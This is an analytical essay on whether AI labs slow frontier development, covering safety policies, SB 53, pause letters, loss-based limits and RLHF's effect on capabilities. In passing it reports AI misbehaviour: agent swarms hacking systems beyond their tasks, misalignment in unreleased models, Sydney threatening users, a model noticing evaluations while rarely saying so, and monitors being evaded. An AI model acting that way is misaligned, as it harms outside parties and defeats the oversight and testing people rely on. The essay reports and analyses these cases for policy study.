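One reading is that Anthropic dropped the promise because of competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

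Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a breach of trust and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. His question has some force because Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which its example would push rivals to adopt safer practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks within months, and they can also follow Anthropic in removing the commitment.

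The other reading is that the first version of the policy could never have worked. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, and some of what it had sketched for them may be impossible for one company to do alone. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem instead of defining the higher levels so that they were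 easy to meet.

Ambiguous tests explain much of the rewrite, but not the part most relevant here, the condition about rivals. If fixed thresholds and lists of safeguards don't work, a company can instead commit to waiting until it can make a strong argument that its model is safe. Version 3.0 includes that commitment, but only for cases in which Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are equally careful. Competition is a clear reason to add that condition. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other signatories made no exception for careless rivals.

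Whether Anthropic was right to add the condition depends on whether one lab's pause makes the world less safe. It may not, since a single lab's restraint lowers the risk somewhat in Gan's model.

Anthropic also replaced some promises with goals. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public targets that it describes as "not hard commitments", and it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It has met some of the targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But building a better testing tool doesn't require a lab to slow down, so meeting that target is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would meet one that did.

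The new text soon made a practical difference. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are consistent because the announcement was about where Anthropic expects its research to go, while the earlier judgment was about one model. Before February, meeting a nearly identical threshold required security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing the model. Version 3.0 recommends roughly that standard for the whole industry, while Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log its AI development comprehensively and submit its risk reports to outside reviewers. Anthropic may have been able to meet the old requirement,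 but it no longer had to.

### When labs did hold models back

Frameworks have also led to real restraint, most clearly in the case of ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though it wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. It had built programs to block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, by its own account to comply with the policy, and some other companies then built similar programs. Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, so the promise held in a case where *C* was small.

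Most delays have come from decisions that no framework required. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months in 2022, before it had a scaling policy. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. He thinks the delay had commercial consequences, and he is probably right, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. He called a much shorter delay to a later model "painful" in a magazine profile copied on Readwise.

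OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A larger training run stayed on hold. OpenAI has also cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman attributed the slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, according to a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. When it wrote that framework, OpenAI evidently hadn't anticipated the problem that made it stop training.

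On November 30, 2026, nine months after it removed the promise to pause, Anthropic announced the restrictions that slowed its work the most. It pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026; ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two further steps. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the programs that detect misuse, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

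Amodei described the training delay as proactive, so the rewritten policy apparently didn't require it. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. The delay looks like good evidence for the aims explanation, because the company stopped after freeing itself from a duty to do so, but its incentives had also changed. AI agents had hacked into real systems that summer, voters had just punished politicians friendly to the industry, and safety researchers were publicly attacking the company. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they clearly didn't punish the delay, which was only six weeks long. A delay long enough to let a rival take the lead would be stronger evidence.

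### What a law adds

Unlike voluntary promises, California's SB 53, a transparency act that also protects some whistleblowers, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the design as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

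In the formula's terms, the law raises *p* and *F* but barely changes *R*, because a lab can still rewrite its framework as long as it explains why. The fine is also tiny compared with the cost of a delay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a lab more than the fine.

A law of this kind can even weaken promises, because an exact promise is easier for the attorney general to enforce than a vague one. In the first public dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, but conceded that its text was ambiguous. Anthropic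 keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy may be harder to enforce under SB 53, although the law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

The law also has gaps in what it covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions before it passed. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, it did not cover the first hacks by an OpenAI system. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer, which suggests that some of the world's most capable models may fall below the threshold.

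Anthropic's stock-market listing may have increased the financial risk of making a false promise more than SB 53 did. The company announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and the damages grow with their losses. But securities law is designed to protect investors from surprises rather than the public from fast AI development, so a company can satisfy it by warning investors that it might one day abandon its safety policy.

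## Do public calls to slow down change the pace?

A company's safety policy, or a state law about it, applies to one developer at a time. People who publicly call for a slowdown usually want every developer to slow down together, so that nobody loses a lead by being careful. The two main waves of such calls came in 2023 and 2026, and almost nobody in either wave promised to slow down alone.

### The pause letter of 2023

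The Future of Life Institute published its open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. It wanted the pause to include "all key actors" and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the labs didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

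More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter calling for a pause, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, so most of the signatories had no control over a large training run. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students who contacted early signatories, found that many were worried mainly about the speed of competition between companies.

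Elon Musk also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. About two weeks earlier, he had registered a company in Nevada, X.AI, which released its first model, Grok, that November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so training it did not go against the letter, even though it looks hypocritical. A pause at GPT-4's level would have suited any company that was still behind OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, instead moved his research to AI safety.

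No frontier lab announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he criticized the letter for lacking technical nuance. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Three days after the proposed six months ended, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

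Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to part of the request, but the institute also wanted independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research, and people could have worked on audits and liability with the models they had. Three years later, METR and Anthropic were still working out what an outside evaluator may see and publish.

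### What people asked for in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a much more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down or propose a date for using the tools.

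These signatories were much closer to the training runs than those of 2023. They included Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They said each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge helps if the labs are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it knew the others would. It achieves little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab gains by hurrying even when it knows its rivals would rather not race.

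Amodei's essay followed in mid-September, and he gave two reasons for writing it. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

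- outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The second needs government support, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

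Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to a call for a slowdown. Hassabis had said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. The three men risked little by saying so, since each endorsed a slowdown that rivals would share.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,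 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In Gan's model of the race, controls like these help much less than a limit on speed would.

| Date | Who | Request or promise | A promise to slow down alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | All labs stop training beyond GPT-4 for six months | No |
| July 2026 | 1,171 lab employees | US support for developing pacing tools | No |
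| Mid-September 2026 | Amodei | Evaluators inside Anthropic now, limits for all labs later | No |
| September 29, 2026 | White House and six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| November 22, 2026 | Pachocki | Common limits based partly on pretraining loss | No |
| November 30, 2026 | Amodei | Anthropic's next model starts training at least six weeks late | Yes |

### What the labs did next

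OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in August, a few weeks after the employees' statement and before Amodei's essay. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a version of its most capable model, and postponed the stock-market listing it had announced in June. But Altman blamed misalignment for the slowdown, and a lab that stops because its own models misbehave would probably have stopped without an open letter. The postponed listing is even harder to interpret, because companies postpone listings for many ordinary reasons.

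OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on sale by November 18, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the cancelled model's training went into its successor, so the cancellation may have delayed the company by months or hardly at all. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

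Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. It listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, a record according to the Associated Press. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't far enough along by then.

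Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, which Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, describes. The effect depends on how fast the cycle already is. If a lab needs *T* days to get from one generation of models to the next, the wait reduces its speed to at least

$$\frac{T}{T + 14}$$

of what it was. A lab with a 90-day cycle would slow down by about 13%. If automation cut the cycle to 14 days, the wait would halve the lab's speed, and no amount of automation could give it more than 26 generations a year. The rule therefore costs Anthropic little now and would cost it a lot in the runaway process that Amodei fears. (The real slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model can keep working during the wait.)

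The evaluator METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time employees inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October, and accepted no money for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began a month before Amodei's essay, so he was partly promising to continue something that was already happening. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Evaluators would probably need more access than METR had to check whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace.

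### Did AI progress get any slower?

Measured progress was fast in the year when people called for a slowdown. Bot Mutiny reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other labs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

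In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organizational investment. In late November, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two labs use different indexes, so their pace may differ less than it appears.

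Neither report can show whether the calls worked. Only about a quarter of the year that METR studied came after the employees' statement. If Anthropic had improved at twice the old rate for nine months and then stopped completely for the last three, its average for the year would have been 1.5 times the old rate. That is still inside METR's interval, so a smaller slowdown would not have been detectable either.

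Better measurements wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that nobody can observe a 2026 without the calls. A before-and-after comparison mixes two things together:

$$\text{after} - \text{before} = (\text{after} - \text{without the calls}) + (\text{without the calls} - \text{before})$$

The effect of the calls is the difference between the pace of progress with them and the pace without them. Suppose progress ran at 2.0 before the calls and rose to 2.2 after them, but would have risen to 2.6 without them because AI was speeding up research. The calls would have slowed progress by 0.4, but comparing the pace before and after would show an increase of 0.2. This comparison can also overstate how much the calls slowed progress. Rogue agents, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and an election campaign all made labs more cautious that autumn, and they also made people more likely to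 call for a slowdown. Comparing labs that heard the calls with labs that didn't would help, but every frontier lab heard them.

Pretraining loss alone could mislead someone about whether the 2023 letter slowed AI progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4, released eight days before the letter, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But the labs had found that reinforcement learning gave them larger gains, and according to Epoch AI, its capability index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about a year after the letter.

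Anthropic's delay of its next model is better evidence, because the company had a planned start date to compare with the new one. We can therefore say that this training run will begin at least six weeks later than it would have. The delay has little effect on the overall pace, though. A lab that progresses 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but stops work for six weeks every year, still progresses about 1.7 times as fast. To return to its old pace, it would have to stop for nearly half of every year.

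### A limit that every lab could measure

For labs to slow down together, they need some way to agree on where to stop. The letter of 2023 used a product as its limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", without defining power. Pachocki suggested a number, pretraining loss, which is a model's average surprise at each piece of a test text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here the text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

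On OpenAI's main test set, which Cotra and Denain say comes from the company's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. At OpenAI's rate of improvement since February 2026, getting from 0.76 to that range takes roughly five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

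Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these monitors to work less well as models improve. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and linked it to the labs' promise, in the White House accord, to establish safety standards.

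Kaplan wants shared measures too but thinks loss alone would make a bad limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises his three reasons. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A lab can change its loss by choosing a different training mix or test format. And a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

His examples support the first point. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

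Comparing labs is also difficult, though this problem is easier to solve. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one lab splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. Only the second model would violate a limit that forbids losses below 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, as long as both labs use the same text.

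Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it passes every limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry about overhang, which is progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. A lab that can't train a bigger model can keep inventing better methods, then jump ahead when the limit ends. A rival could steal those methods in the meantime.

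Larsen and colleagues still think labs should adopt the limit, preferably together with limits on algorithmic research. A delay gives safety work more time even if labs later make up some of the lost progress, and labs can improve an imperfect standard once they have one. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on pretraining alone would come too late.

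Kaplan would instead track a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors in the labs to check the figures. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear, but a lab can forecast a model's loss before training it and can't test whether the model evades monitoring until afterward. A good agreement would probably use loss to decide which runs may start and Kaplan's measures to decide what labs may do with the results.

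### The case against slowing down

Critics of the 2023 letter said that a pause would let China catch up, and Amodei still rejects a full pause partly for this reason. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he writes in an essay quoted by the Associated Press. But he argues that a slowdown is different from a halt, because if the United States is some months ahead, its labs can spend part of that lead on safety and still be ahead. This works only while the lead is larger than the delay, and only if rivals can't steal what the labs have already built. Better security could therefore protect a lead as well as speed does. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei gives security and alignment as the two uses of the delay.

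Slowing down would also mean that some people die waiting for cures. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, a six-week delay saves more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would have to lower it by about 0.4 to 0.7 points. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% and expects safety researchers to use the time reasonably well should accept either delay. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could accept the six weeks but not the year.

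Other critics think pacing is too weak. Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on his post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. Amodei replies that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Stein-Perlman's point is a serious problem for any limit that ends at a milestone. If the milestone can't be reached, the limit either becomes permanent or is abandoned under commercial pressure. Labs would therefore have to specify the milestone much more exactly than Pachocki did.

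Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, objects to who is choosing the pace. He agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the company that was winning. Amodei (2026) replied in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by asking for laws that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and ban training or deploying models beyond certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five such principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

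A law would address the complaint about self-regulation, but its details could still favour the companies that helped to draft it. Followers have a selfish reason to prefer a limit on how capable a model may be, like the one in the 2023 letter, because it lets them catch up with the leader. Leading labs have a selfish reason to prefer a limit on how fast models may improve, which keeps everyone in the same order. A company's support for a limit is stronger evidence of its motives when the company would lose its position under that limit.

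## Can safety research be done without advancing capabilities?

Proposals to slow AI development assume that safety researchers will use the extra time to make AI safer without also making it more capable. That is hard to guarantee, because people want much the same things from a safe assistant as from a useful one. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to do something nobody wanted and is also much easier to sell.

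### Training from human feedback

The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

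$$\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

The language model generates answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

Several of the people who developed RLHF were mainly worried about safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends his work on it at OpenAI. He wanted a basic solution in place so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge. He also thought that people learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. On whether the work sped up capabilities, he wrote that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' revenue, and that others would have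 developed it once it became so. His "wild guess" was that his work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his estimates RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer.

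Christiano and Habryka disagree mainly about what OpenAI could have sold without RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have been about as successful, because people were reacting to a free, convenient product and to several years of progress they hadn't noticed. Habryka thought such a chatbot would have been much harder to control, and therefore much less profitable.

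Two comparisons are relevant here, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests the effect of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback. The successor may also have had different pretraining data. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. People guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had instead trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

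Another objection was that Christiano's defence undermines itself, since his work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. So the objection doesn't settle the question, but it shows that the benefit and the harm both depend on RLHF arriving sooner. If safety researchers got RLHF three years early, companies selling chatbots did too, and the work was worthwhile only if the safety researchers used those years well.

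Christiano conceded much of that point. The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. They needed models about 100 times as large as he had expected, so researchers could have worked on other things and waited for someone else to develop RLHF. RLHF may also have advanced capabilities more than either man estimated in early 2023, because it probably gave labs practice at reinforcement learning on language models, which later produced some of their largest gains in capability.

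### When a safety score is really a capability score

If a researcher's intentions don't show whether a project is safety work, perhaps measurements can. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. They gave each model a general capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s result on test *j*, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread, the score is

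$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

The weights *w* spread the models out as much as possible along a single line, which captured 71% of the variation in results for 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

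| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28% |
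| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four rows are about as good at measuring capability as the capability tests themselves. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. MT-Bench measures roughly what RLHF trains for, which fits the view that pleasing people and being capable are hard to separate. (The result for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, because a model that knows more in general will usually know more about biology.)

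Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They think incentives encourage it. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and colleagues tend to accept anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work. This is another reason to be cautious about a lab's own figures for its safety spending.

But a correlation across models doesn't show that safety research adds capability. Larger models may do better on TruthfulQA for reasons unrelated to anything safety researchers did. Ren and colleagues give a similar example. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches the truth, combines calibration with accuracy. It has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model. They reply that people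 stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises its new model's score, but not a researcher who tested a method on a fixed model.

Safety work can speed up capability research even when its results have a low correlation with capability scores. Making a chatbot resist jailbreaks won't improve its mathematics, but it may persuade a bank to buy it, and the revenue can pay for a larger model. If RLHF sped up AI, it did so partly by making models easier to sell, which a capability score would not have measured.

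A more informative test is to change one model and measure both its safety and its capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduced ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. They rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. The best methods reduced all ten faults. Knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases and mathematics scores in seven, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them.

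Each of those falls was within the margin of error, but ten falls out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries if the tests were independent. The tests weren't fully independent, since the ten cases shared five models, but the loss is probably real. So safety training doesn't always make a model more useful, and here it seems to have made the models slightly worse at what RLHF improves. A lab under commercial pressure will prefer methods like RLHF.

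### Putting protective technology first

Such comparisons draw on differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, rather than favor or oppose progress in general. For example, a vaccine should exist before anyone can make the disease. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this idea to AI and warns that the necessary coordination may be difficult. It also argues that delaying AI eventually stops being worthwhile, once another year of safety research removes less risk than other new technologies add in that year.

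For a single project, the idea gives a simple test. Suppose a project brings adequate safety methods *s* months closer and dangerous AI *c* months closer. The project helps if

$$s > c$$

A safety project can be worth doing even if it advances capabilities. Suppose safety researchers make up 3% of the field, and each adds a tenth as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does. Together they speed up capability work by about 0.3%, or roughly a day a year, which is a small speedup in exchange for all of the world's safety research. Christiano made a similar numerical argument. But averages can hide the effect of a rare project like RLHF, which may have advanced capabilities more than hundreds of other projects combined.

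Since nobody can measure *s* or *c* in advance, people have proposed rules of thumb:

- leave a method to capability researchers if they will need it for their products anyway;
- choose problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, and report how closely a new safety benchmark tracks capability (Ren and colleagues);
- require an argument that the work addresses an important failure, instead of assuming that anything called alignment helps (Christiano).

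These rules conflict over scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues found that scalable oversight benchmarks measure capability, and concluded that many of the field's methods are repackaged ways to get better answers. Christiano thinks some of the most promising work is training models to answer correctly when people can't judge the answers. Both could be right about what the work does, because a lab needs such methods both to sell a superhuman scientist and to supervise one safely. The first rule would therefore leave the research to product teams. That makes sense only if those teams will solve the whole problem, including cases where a wrong answer looks right and satisfies the customer.

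### Does automation help both kinds of research equally?

AI agents now do much of the research at frontier labs, and they may not speed up safety and capability work equally. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that they will favour capability work because capability is easier to score. The best models solved about 20% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when it came out in 2024, and more than 85% by early 2026. Safety tests are less trustworthy because a model that recognises one can behave well only during the test. Lermen cites evidence that Claude Mythos Preview internally registered that it was being tested in 29% of transcripts but mentioned this in only about 1%. A model can cheat on a mathematics test too, but it can't solve a problem just by recognising the test.

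Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that unreliable evaluation also slows the automation of capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. But he warns that mistakes may do less harm in other fields, and that the solution could arrive too late. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The forecast comes from a model built in about a week from one person's ratings of ten research areas, so it states the argument more than it supports it.

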